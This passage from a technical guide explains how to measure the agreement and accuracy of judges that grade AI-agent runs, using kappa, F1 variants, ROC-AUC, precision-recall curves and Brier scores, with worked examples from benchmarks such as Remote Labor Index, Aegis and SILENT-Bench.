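The Universal Verifier's internal scores are probably too high, because its main developer used those 140 runs to improve it over 32 experiments. The Browserbase runs are a better test, but their labels are not fully independent of the verifier. The annotators saw its criteria, but not its scores, before giving their first verdicts. They then saw its verdict and scores and could revise their own verdicts. They changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, and kappa between the verifier and the annotators rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Kappa measures only agreement, so this rise does not show whether the revised verdicts were more accurate.

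A larger comparison used the Universal Verifier's verdicts as the reference on almost 600 WebVoyager tasks. WebVoyager's own judge agreed with the verifier on 63% of Fara-7B's runs and 78% of GPT-5's, but kappa was 0.33 for both agents. Both judges labeled most of GPT-5's runs successes, so they would have agreed on many of them even if their verdicts had been unrelated.

### What counts as a good kappa

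Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary, and crossing one is not a statistical test. The labels don't depend on the number of runs, the harm done by each kind of error or the success rate, even though a judge with fixed recall and specificity gets a different kappa when the success rate changes.

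By this scale, the Universal Verifier's agreement is "substantial" on one set and "moderate" on the other, though the two kappas differ by only 0.06. Agreement between people is a more useful standard. Pairs of Browserbase annotators had kappas of 0.53 to 0.57 on the outcome label, so the verifier's 0.58 is about as high as the agreement between two annotators on these runs.

Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other also requires using the same runs. In an earlier test on 300 tasks, cited by Rosset and colleagues, WebVoyager's judge matched human verdicts 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, and agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other. On the 106 Browserbase runs, its kappa was 0.13.

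### High agreement between human raters

Rare successes inflate agreement between people in the same way. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from professional freelancers and gave them to AI agents. Three human evaluators judged each deliverable, and a majority vote decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The six agents passed between 0.8% and 2.5% of the projects, and the evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

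Two raters who each pass 2.5% of projects independently would agree on 0.025² + 0.975², or 95.1%, of projects. At a pass rate of 0.8%, they would agree on 98.4%. The reported 94.4% agreement is lower than both, so on its own it is not evidence that the evaluators could recognise acceptable work.

It doesn't follow that their kappa was negative. The 2.5% is what remained after the majority vote and after Mazeika and colleagues had checked every pass themselves, and individual evaluators may have passed more. If the 94.4% is the share of pairs that gave the same pass-or-fail verdict, they must have done. Two raters who each pass 2.5% can disagree on at most 5% of projects, and these disagreed on 5.6%, which requires an average pass rate of at least 2.8%. Kappa depends heavily on the true figure:

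| Pass rate of each rater | Expected agreement | Kappa if they agree on 94.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |

We can't tell which of these rows applies without the raters' totals. By comparison, the annotators of Wang, Gu and colleagues' phone runs agreed only 88.4% of the time, but their kappa was about 0.77 if each called about half of the runs successes.

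Mazeika and colleagues do give a chance level for another measure. Evaluators who compared two agents' work, with the option of calling it equal, agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% for random answers. If all three answers were equally common, kappa would be about 0.35, which could be higher than the kappa for the 94.4% figure.

The study has better evidence elsewhere for the low pass rates. Two of the researchers checked every pass and also judged the agents' work on 50 random projects, where they found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that at most 5.8% of failures were mistaken. That limit is still more than twice the best agent's pass rate.

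Pass rates on the index have since risen. Scale AI's online leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.33% for Opus 4.8 and 6.25% for GPT-5.5. Two raters who each passed 15.8% of projects at random would be expected to agree on 73.4% of them, so 94.4% agreement on Fable 5's work would mean a kappa of about 0.79. The leaderboard still lists 94.4% agreement, but that figure comes from the 2025 study of weaker agents, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work became more complex.

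The index's other developer also tried to replace the evaluators with an AI judge, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its developers tuned the judge on earlier agents until it passed about 3% of projects, close to the human rate of 3.3%. Similar pass rates don't show that the judge and people passed the same projects, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with 3.3% pass rates would agree on 93.6% of projects by chance. When the pass rates differ, kappa has an upper limit below 1. On GPT-5.5's work, the judge passed 17.9% of projects and people passed 6.25%, so kappa could be at most 0.47, even if the judge passed every project that people passed.

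## Compute F1 on the success class, and check which F1 was reported

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Unlike accuracy and kappa, it ignores correctly predicted failures, which give All-fail its high accuracy on a hard benchmark.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two. An ordinary average would score All-success too highly: its precision of 10% and recall of 100% average 55%, almost as high as Informative's 59%. Their harmonic means are 0.18 and 0.55.

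Writing precision and recall as counts and simplifying gives a second formula:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of successes predicted as successes, FP (false positives) is the number of failures predicted as successes, and FN (false negatives) is the number of successes predicted as failures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Calculation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-fail | 0/0 | 0% | 0 ÷ (0 + 0 + 20) | 0 |
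| Near-all-fail | 50% | 5% | 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 19) | 0.09 |
| Informative | 43% | 75% | 30 ÷ (30 + 20 + 5) | 0.55 |
| All-success | 10% | 100% | 40 ÷ (40 + 180 + 0) | 0.18 |

FP + FN is the judge's total number of errors. All-fail makes fewer errors than Informative, but it correctly predicts no successes, so its F1 is 0. If someone added 1,000 failed runs and Informative correctly predicted that all of them would fail, its accuracy would rise from 87.5% to 97.9% and its F1 would still be 0.55.

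F1 can therefore rank two sets of verdicts differently from accuracy and kappa. For *Pothen* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models identify museum objects, two annotators checked whether the models' answers matched the catalogue. They agreed more often about an object's creator than about its period (89.4% against 86.5%), and kappa was higher (0.77 against 0.73), but F1 was lower (0.85 against 0.87). These figures imply that the annotators accepted about 35% of the creator answers and 53% of the period answers. They agreed that an answer was wrong more often for creators than for periods, and F1 doesn't count those agreements.

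### When precision is 0/0

All-fail never predicts success, so its precision is 0 correct verdicts out of 0. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) point out in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that the harmonic mean of precision and recall is undefined when there are no true positives, but the count formula still works, and for All-fail it gives 0 ÷ 20 = 0.

Many Python users calculate F1 with scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*. When precision was undefined, older versions set both it and F1 to 0 by default and printed a warning. Newer versions treat F1 as undefined only when TP, FP and FN are all 0. All-fail's F1 is 0 under either rule, as long as at least one run succeeded. Its precision is better reported as "undefined" than as 0, because a precision of 0 would mean it had predicted success and been wrong every time.

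F1 is still undefined if no run succeeded and the judge predicted no successes. The function then returns 0 with a warning, unless the user tells it to return 1 or to leave the score out of averages. This choice can change the average when F1 is calculated separately for each task. Of the 90 terminal tasks in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, 29 had no successful runs. Averaged over the 90 tasks, All-fail's F1 would be 0 if the undefined scores counted as 0 or were left out, and 0.32 if they counted as 1. A judge that averaged 0.60 on the other 61 tasks and made no false success verdicts on the 29 would get 0.41 if the undefined scores counted as 0, 0.60 if they were left out, and 0.73 if they counted as 1. Pooling all the runs before calculating F1 avoids the problem.

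### Other scores called F1

With failure as the positive class, All-fail has 180 true positives, 20 false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 is 360 ÷ 380, or 0.95. Papers also report averages over the two classes, often without stating which one they used. scikit-learn offers these:

- Macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores.
- Weighted F1 is their average weighted by the number of runs in each class.
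- Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of both classes, then applies the count formula once.

| Judge | Success F1 | Failure F1 | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-fail | 0 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Near-all-fail | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Informative | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.875 |
| All-success | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

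Micro F1 over both classes equals accuracy, so switching from accuracy to micro F1 because successes are rare doesn't change the score. Every wrong verdict is a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so Informative's 175 correct verdicts and 25 errors give a micro F1 of 350 ÷ (350 + 25 + 25), or 0.875.

Weighted F1 is almost as bad. Failures make up 90% of the runs, so All-fail's F1 of 0.95 on failures gets nine times the weight of its F1 of 0 on successes. All-fail's weighted F1 is therefore 0.85, less than four points below Informative's.

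Macro F1 gives all-fail's 0 on the success class half the weight in the average, so it separates the judges much better. All-fail still scores 0.47, which can look like a mediocre score from a judge with some skill. At a success rate of p, its macro F1 is (1 − p) ÷ (2 − p), which approaches 0.5 as successes get rarer.

When a paper gives accuracy and the success rate, a reader can sometimes rule out the success-class F1. For a given number of errors, F1 is highest when the judge finds every success and all its errors are false successes. So

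highest possible success F1 = 2p ÷ (2p + error rate)

With p at 10% and an accuracy of 87.5%, the limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.325, or 0.62. All four of Informative's other F1 scores are above that limit. If a paper with these figures reports an F1 of 0.89, the score must be a failure-class F1, an average, or a mistake.

### Two formulas for macro F1

Even "macro F1" can refer to two different formulas, as Opitz and Burst (2019) found in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. What they call averaged F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, which is how scikit-learn calculates it. What they call F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of precision averaged over the classes and recall averaged over the classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds an early mention of the second formula in a 2009 paper and lists several later papers that use it.

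Opitz and Burst proved that the two can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. That can happen with the 200 runs. Suppose a cautious judge predicts success once and is right, and a bolder one finds 12 of the 20 successes but also makes 40 false success verdicts:

| Judge | Success F1 | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 1 correct success, 0 false | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
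| Bolder: 12 correct successes, 40 false | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The cautious judge's single success verdict is correct, so its precision on successes is 100%. Its recall on failures is also 100%. F1 of averages combines these two numbers although they belong to different classes, so the judge's 5% recall on successes lowers its score only a little. A judge that misses 19 of 20 successes should not get the higher score here, so averaged F1 is safer than F1 of averages when successes are rare. Reporting F1 for each class separately is better still.

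### All-success is the baseline to beat

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argues that F1 and its relatives are unsuitable in most contexts. That is too harsh for a test with few successes, where leaving out the correct failures is what exposes All-fail. But F1 has a weakness at the other extreme. All-success has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is

2p ÷ (1 + p)

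All-success has an F1 of 0.18 when 10% of runs succeed and 0.95 when 90% do. On the phone runs of Wang, Gu and colleagues, where 52.8% succeeded, it would score 0.69. Its kappa would be 0 in all three cases. An F1 of 0.69 is therefore good evidence of skill on a hard benchmark, but on the phone runs a judge could get it by predicting success every time.

Calling every run a success also gives the highest expected F1 that a judge with no information can get. If a judge labels a random share q of the runs as successes, its expected F1 is 2pq ÷ (p + q), where p is the share of runs that succeed. This rises with q. When p is 10%, labeling 10% of the runs as successes gives an F1 of 0.10, and labeling all of them gives 0.18. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier that gives every case the same score gets its highest expected F1 by calling every case positive, however rare positives are.

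The same work shows that if a judge's probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the judge can reach. For a judge whose best F1 is 0.55, that means predicting success whenever the estimated chance is at least about 27%, compared with 50% to maximise accuracy. Tuning a weak judge for F1 can push it toward All-success, while tuning it for accuracy can push it toward All-fail. Lipton and colleagues studied software that assigns 26,853 subject labels to medical articles. The threshold that maximised macro F1 made the software often assign rare labels when it had lost the information needed to recognise them.

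A gap of several F1 points between two judges may come from where their developers set the thresholds. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports a test on 100,000 examples from a highly imbalanced dataset, in which changing only the threshold raised one classifier's F1 from 58.0% to 67.5%, the highest possible on that data.

### Labelling every speaker faulty

This weakness has affected a published benchmark on agent failures. Aegis consists of conversations between several AI agents in which something went wrong, and a judge has to name the set of agents at fault. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), the researchers compared GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with a predictor that blames everyone. It sees only the list of speakers and labels all of them faulty. On 600 conversations they got these scores:

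| | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 | Macro F1 | Exact set correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.0% | 45.1% | 50.0% | 15.3% | 20.7% |
| Every speaker faulty | 37.8% | 70.2% | 49.2% | 18.1% | 1.5% |

Micro F1 here pools the verdicts from all the conversations but counts only "faulty" as positive, so it is not the same as accuracy. The 0.8-point difference between GPT-4.1 and a trivial predictor that never reads the conversation has a 95% interval from −1.3 to +2.8, so the two cannot be distinguished on this measure. The trivial predictor even scores higher on macro F1, which on Aegis averages over the speakers' names. But GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 124 conversations, compared with only 9 for the trivial predictor.

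In F1, the predictor's high recall makes up for its low precision, but a developer who has to investigate every accused agent loses time on each false accusation. Exact-set accuracy gives no credit for a set with even one wrong name, so it heavily penalises blaming every agent. But it is strict, because a judge that finds two of three faulty agents gets the same zero as one that finds none.

Part of the tie came from a fault in the data. The predictor's recall should have been 100%, but 417 of the names in the labels did not match any listed speaker, 275 of them only because of capital letters or spaces. After Xu and Gao corrected those, GPT-4.1 led by 4.3 points on micro F1 (67.3% against 62.9%), and the interval no longer included zero. On exact sets the lead was still 19.5 points. The corrected result is the fairer test of micro F1, which still makes a large difference in usefulness look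 small. The result covers only one old judge, so it is weak evidence of how well current models assign blame.

### Recall of a judge that guesses

Recall is even easier to inflate when it is reported alone. If a judge labels runs as successes at random, its expected recall equals the share of all runs it labels as successes. A random judge that labels 75% of runs as successes therefore has an expected recall of 75%, the same as Informative, which labels only 17.5% of runs as successes. The random judge also mislabels 75% of failed runs on average, while Informative mislabels 11%.

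*trajectory-judge* contains an unusually clear case, because its design guarantees that the judge could not have detected the faults. The test uses scripted runs of a customer-support agent that handles refunds. A program creates each faulty run by making one change to a correct run, such as skipping the eligibility check. The positive class is "faulty", which differs slightly from failure because 175 of the 300 faults leave the refund or escalation correct.

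Four of the six types of fault do not change the agent's final reply. One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and that reply, so its input was the same for the faulty run and the clean original. It still had a recall of 34% to 76% on these four types. In all 151 pairs where it judged both runs, it gave them the same verdict, so its recall was just the rate at which it flagged the clean originals.

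That rate depended on the kind of request. The judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund and 10 of the other 66. Its recall was 34% on the two fault types that occurred in every kind of request, and 74% and 76% on the two that occurred only in refunds. The higher recall on refunds doesn't show that the judge was good at spotting wrong refund amounts, because it also flagged most of the clean refunds. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

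The paper recommends subtracting the flag rate on the clean originals from recall. For the judge that read only replies, the difference is zero on the four types. Runs by real agents have no clean originals, but a researcher can still compare recall with the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict to the other class. For Informative, recall is 75% and the rate for the other class is 11%.

F1 does not correct the problem in this test, because three quarters of the 400 runs are faulty and flagging everything scores 0.86. In the table, the last two columns follow from the published counts:

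| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | F1, faulty positive | F1, clean positive | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 100% | 100% | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| 8B model, every step | 99% | 100% | 0.85 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 14B model, reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 14B model, every step | 86% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

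The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (8B), flagged 397 of the 400 runs as faulty, and the three it passed were also faulty. Its F1 for faulty runs is still higher than that of the fixed rules, which found two thirds of the faults with no false alarms. When clean runs, the rarer class, are treated as the positive class, the model's F1 is 0 and the rules' F1 is 0.67.

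## Use ROC-AUC to tell a badly set threshold from a judge that knows nothing

All-fail scores zero on kappa and on success-class F1, and so does any judge that answers "failure" for every run. A judge that scores each run will do this if every score lies below its threshold, even if it gave its highest scores to the runs that succeeded. Lowering the threshold would fix that judge, but it wouldn't help one whose scores are unrelated to the outcomes. ROC-AUC can separate these two cases because it uses the scores, while accuracy, kappa and F1 use only the verdicts.

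### Counting pairs

Suppose an agent made ten runs and two succeeded. A judge gave the two successes scores of 0.40 and 0.20. It gave the eight failures 0.30, 0.25 and six scores of 0.10 or less. Pairing every success with every failure makes 2 × 8 = 16 pairs, and ROC-AUC is the share of pairs in which the success has the higher score. The success at 0.40 beats all eight failures. The success at 0.20 beats six and loses to two. So

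ROC-AUC = (8 + 6) ÷ 16 = 0.875

A perfect ranking has a ROC-AUC of 1 and a completely reversed one has 0. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so a judge that gives every run the same score gets exactly 0.5, however rare successes are. Random scores also average 0.5.

With the usual threshold of 0.5, this judge calls all ten runs failures. Other thresholds give very different results from the same ten scores:

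| Threshold | Correct successes | False successes | Accuracy | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.22 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 80% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 0 | 0.33 |

Each threshold also gives one point on a graph of recall against the share of failures that the judge calls successes. These points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. In this example, recall is 50% until the judge calls a quarter of the failures successes, and 100% after that. The area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, the same value that counting pairs gives.

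Making failure the positive class leaves ROC-AUC unchanged if the score is also reversed, so that a high value means failure. Reversing only the classes or only the score turns an ROC-AUC of 0.875 into 0.125, so a value far below 0.5 usually indicates a mistake in the code.

Software will also calculate ROC-AUC from verdicts coded as 1 and 0. Many pairs then tie, and the result equals the balanced accuracy, (recall + specificity) ÷ 2. On the 200 runs, this is 0.50 for All-fail and All-success, 0.52 for Near-all-fail and 0.82 for Informative. In the ten-run example, the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 would give 0.50, although the scores give 0.875. A researcher who saves only the verdicts therefore loses the evidence that the judge could rank the runs.

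### A judge that no threshold can fix

Naagarajan and Streif tested a judge that called nearly every run a failure, then checked whether its scores contained any information beyond those verdicts. Their collection, SILENT-Bench, has 660 customer-service runs from τ-bench, of which 64 succeeded. In most of the failures, the agent gave up and politely handed the customer to a human, without any error message. The judge, which read the full transcript of each run, was Mistral-Small-24B, an open language model from a different family than the agent.

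The first prompt asked the judge to score, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the run had failed. The judge returned 100 for 640 runs and 0 for the other 20. All 64 successes were among the 640, so all 20 of its success verdicts were wrong. It got 576 of the 660 runs right, an accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 90.3% for All-fail. Its kappa was about −0.05.

The ROC-AUC of those scores was 0.483. Because there were only two different scores, this equals balanced accuracy, the average of recall (0) and specificity (576/596). The value shows that the verdicts were almost constant, which was already clear from the counts.

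Naagarajan and Streif therefore asked the same model for a yes-or-no verdict and used a finer score, the probability the model gave to the failure answer. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word before it writes one. The 660 runs received 642 different scores. "Failure" was still the more probable answer for 99.1% of runs, all but about six, so accuracy was between 89.4% and 91.2%, depending on how many of those six had succeeded.

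With these finer scores, ROC-AUC was 0.433, with a 95% interval from 0.358 to 0.501. The judge gave successful runs a slightly higher average probability of failure (0.955) than failed runs (0.937). Because the interval just reaches 0.5, this is weak evidence that the judge ranks runs backwards, but it is good evidence that its ranking was not useful and that a better threshold would not have helped.

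The outcomes were partly predictable from the runs. Failed runs tended to have more steps, and ranking the runs by number of steps gave a ROC-AUC of 0.716. A detector that compared the agent's internal activations with those from known successful runs reached 0.787. The judge had no access to the agent's activations or to examples of successful runs.

Naagarajan and Streif attribute the judge's failure mainly to the information it was given. Success on τ-bench depends on the final state of a database, and some tasks require no change to it, so a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. They also say that the result applies only to this judge with this prompt and does not set an upper limit for language-model judges. Judging would be easier, though more expensive, with the task specification and access to the database. However, they cite a broader test on τ²-bench,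 a later version of the benchmark, in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65.

A coarse scale can hide a good ranking, so it is still worth trying a finer score before dismissing a judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), four language models scored 16 answers to each of 300 prompts. An average of 10 to 15 of the 16 answers tied for the top score on a scale from 1 to 6, but only two to four did on a scale from 1 to 100. With the finer scale, the judges' success at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in pairwise comparisons rose from 51–68% to 72–91%.

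### A judge that never reaches the threshold

In the same work, one judge's verdicts were all negative, but its scores may have been informative. Subramanian used 292 web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench, whose experts also recorded whether the agent caused unintended side effects. They found side effects in 19 runs, so side effects are the rare positive class. One of the judges was Kev-4B, a small "decision model" that returns a probability for each question without writing text.

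The highest probability Kev-4B gave to a side effect was 0.425, so at a threshold of 0.5 it predicted none. This gives it an accuracy of about 93%, but a kappa and an F1 of 0. Its ROC-AUC was 0.617, which means that in about 62% of pairs of one run with a side effect and one without, it gave the run with the side effect the higher probability.

Kev-4B's ROC-AUC of 0.617 is better than the SILENT-Bench judge's 0.433, but 19 positive cases are too few to be confident that Kev-4B has any skill. Subramanian gives no confidence interval, but a standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.48 to 0.76, which includes chance level (0.5). The sensible next step would be to try a lower threshold for Kev-4B on new runs, and to give the SILENT-Bench judge more information or replace it.

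### What moving the threshold can change

The same 292 runs also have success labels, and on these the threshold made two judges with similar rankings look very different. About 32% of the runs succeeded. Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, had a ROC-AUC of 0.874, and Kev-4B had 0.887, a difference too small to distinguish them. The counts below follow from their published precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5:

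| Judge | ROC-AUC | Correct successes | False successes | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.874 | 32 of 92 | 4 of 200 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Kev-4B | 0.887 | 81 of 92 | 43 of 200 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Kev-4B's F1 is 25 points higher than Haiku's, mainly because Kev-4B predicts success for 124 runs and Haiku for only 36. Subramanian also concludes that the F1 advantage comes from the threshold, not from a better ability to tell successes from failures.

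ROC-AUC can also understate how much judges differ in practice, because it averages over every threshold, including ones nobody would choose. GPT-5.6 with reasoning had a ROC-AUC of 0.918, only 0.03 above Kev-4B's. At a threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.6 found 65% of the successes with a precision of 81%. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its precision was about the same, it found only 29% of them. Someone who needs reliable success verdicts should therefore also compare the judges' recall at the required precision.

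A better threshold can be valuable even when the judge's ranking stays the same. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models nine contracts in turn, each to solve one programming task. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 if it solved the task and losing $1 if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve the next one, so accepting every contract, as All-success would, earned nothing on average.

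As Claude Sonnet 3.5 saw its failures, it accepted far fewer contracts, ending at close to half of them, and its profits rose. Its ROC-AUC didn't improve, and its stated chances of success fell only a little, so in effect it had raised its threshold for accepting a contract. GPT-4.1 barely changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero.

A threshold should be chosen on different runs from the ones used to report the score. In the ten-run example, 0.35 looks like a good choice partly because the labels were visible when it was chosen. On another ten runs, the best threshold might be 0.15 or 0.45. The usual method is to choose the threshold on one set of labelled runs, fix it, and calculate accuracy, kappa and F1 on another set.

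Naagarajan and Streif chose thresholds that flagged a fixed share of known successes as failures, which requires no labelled failures. On a smaller collection of 165 runs, their combined detector caught 58% of failures when they let it flag 5% of successes, 63% at 10% and 71% at 20%. The collection had only 21 successes, so a 5% limit corresponds to about one run.

### Ranking and calibration

A judge can rank runs well and still give badly wrong probabilities. Its probabilities are calibrated if they match how often runs succeed, so that about 30% of the runs given a 30% chance do succeed. ROC-AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose we halve every score in the ten-run example and add 0.5. The successes now have scores of 0.70 and 0.60, and every failure has at least 0.50. ROC-AUC is still 0.875, but at a threshold of 0.5 the judge predicts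 success for every run.

A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without separating successes from failures. An example is one that gives every run a 10% chance of success when 10% of runs succeed. Its ROC-AUC is 0.5 because it gives every run the same score.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is a common measure of probability estimates. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. For a forecaster that always states the success rate p, it is

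p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

At a success rate of 10%, this is 0.09. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and one that always says 50% scores 0.25, so 0.09 can look like the score of a skilled judge. Even All-fail, treated as a forecaster that always says 0%, scores 0.10. Brier scores therefore need the same kind of constant baseline as accuracy. The Brier skill score includes it:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score ÷ [p × (1 − p)]

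The Brier skill score is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for always forecasting the success rate, and negative for estimates worse than that constant forecast. If the six lowest scores in the ten-run example were all 0.10, the judge's Brier score would be 0.121. Always forecasting 20% would score 0.16, so the judge's skill score would be 0.24. The change that moved every score above 0.5 raises the Brier score to 0.288 and lowers the skill score to −0.80 without changing the ranking.

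### Agents that estimate their own success

Kaddour and colleagues measured both ranking and calibration in their test of coding agents on 100 tasks. For the estimates made after a run, the model worked as a second agent that could explore the changed code but had only read access, so that it couldn't look at the test results. The last two columns below compare the Brier score of these estimates with that of always stating the model's success rate:

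| Model | Success rate | Average estimate | ROC-AUC | Brier score | Constant's Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 | −0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 | −2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.8 |

All three models were far too confident, Gemini 3 Pro most of all. They also had a lower ROC-AUC than the ten-run judge, which never gave a score above 0.40. The ROC-AUC interval is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.5, so neither model's ranking is clearly better than chance.

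An agent can become less overconfident without getting better at recognising bad patches, so the two need separate measures. Kaddour and colleagues told the estimating agent to search for bugs before giving its estimate. The average estimate fell for all three models, and their Brier scores improved, though all remained worse than the constant predictor's. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by almost the same amount on successful runs (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points), and its ROC-AUC did not improve, going from 0.58 to 0.55.

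For the other two models, estimates fell more on failed runs than on successful ones, by 18 points compared with 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and by 16 compared with 8 for Claude Opus 4.5. ROC-AUC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5. A real improvement in judgment would produce this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Overconfidence alone is fairly easy to correct. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts stated estimates into probabilities that match known outcomes. For GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates, it reduced the calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual success rates, from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug search reduced the error only to 0.30. But always estimating 35%, the actual success rate on these runs, would give a calibration error of 0, so an error of 0.01 doesn't show that the estimates are useful for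 choosing between patches. Platt scaling also leaves ROC-AUC unchanged as long as the fitted curve rises, because the estimates stay in the same order.

An agent can become more pessimistic as it works without getting better at telling which runs will succeed. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through its runs to 17% three quarters of the way through, which would probably turn most of its verdicts from success to failure. Over the same period, its ROC-AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. The estimates fell more on runs that succeeded (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points).

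Other tests have found better rankings. Barkan and colleagues also asked models to estimate their chances on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks they could solve above the ones they couldn't. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step had an average ROC-AUC of 0.85, though this may partly reflect the models recognising easy questions.

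Halfway through the runs, however, none of the signals that Li and colleagues tested had an average ROC-AUC above 0.60. They attribute this to agents often switching lines of search, so that early confidence refers to a plan the agent later drops. The near-chance results from Kaddour and colleagues don't establish a general limit on self-assessment. Recognising that a search has found a convincing answer may be easier than recognising that a plausible patch will fail hidden tests.

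### Precision-recall curves

When successes are rare, a judge can have a good ROC-AUC and still rank many failures near the top. A precision-recall curve makes these errors easier to see. It plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, so, like F1, it ignores correctly predicted failures.

The area under this curve is often calculated as average precision: the precision at each success, going down the ranking from the highest score, averaged over all the successes. In the ten-run example, the successes rank first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 at the first success and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 0.75.

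Another judge might put a failure first and the two successes second and third. It also orders two of the 16 pairs wrongly, so its ROC-AUC is the same 0.875. Its average precision is lower, at (1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 2 = 0.58, because its top-ranked run is a failure. The first judge is better for a researcher who has time to check only a few runs.

The baseline for this area is the success rate p, not 0.5. If the scores are random, about a fraction p of the runs above any threshold will succeed, so precision stays near p along the whole curve. The baseline in the ten-run example is 0.20, so an area of 0.42 would be more than twice the baseline there. The same area would be below the baseline on a collection where half the runs succeed.

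Kaddour and colleagues also report this area. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it was 0.52 for estimates made before the run and 0.42 for those made afterwards, against a baseline of 0.35. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was between 0.21 and 0.27 for all the methods they tried, against a baseline of 0.22. This is consistent with its ROC-AUC, which was close to 0.5.

The choice of positive class affects the area under the precision-recall curve much more than it affects ROC-AUC. On SILENT-Bench, random scores would give a precision-recall area of about 0.10 if success is the positive class and 0.90 if failure is, while ROC-AUC would be about 0.5 either way.

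## Count false successes and missed successes separately

Moving a judge's threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other, and kappa and F1 can stay almost the same while this happens. Suppose a fifth judge, Strict, reads the same 200 runs as the other four. It predicts success only 11 times and is right 8 times:

| Judge | Correct successes | False successes | Missed successes | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
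|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 15 | 20 | 5 | 43% | 75% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
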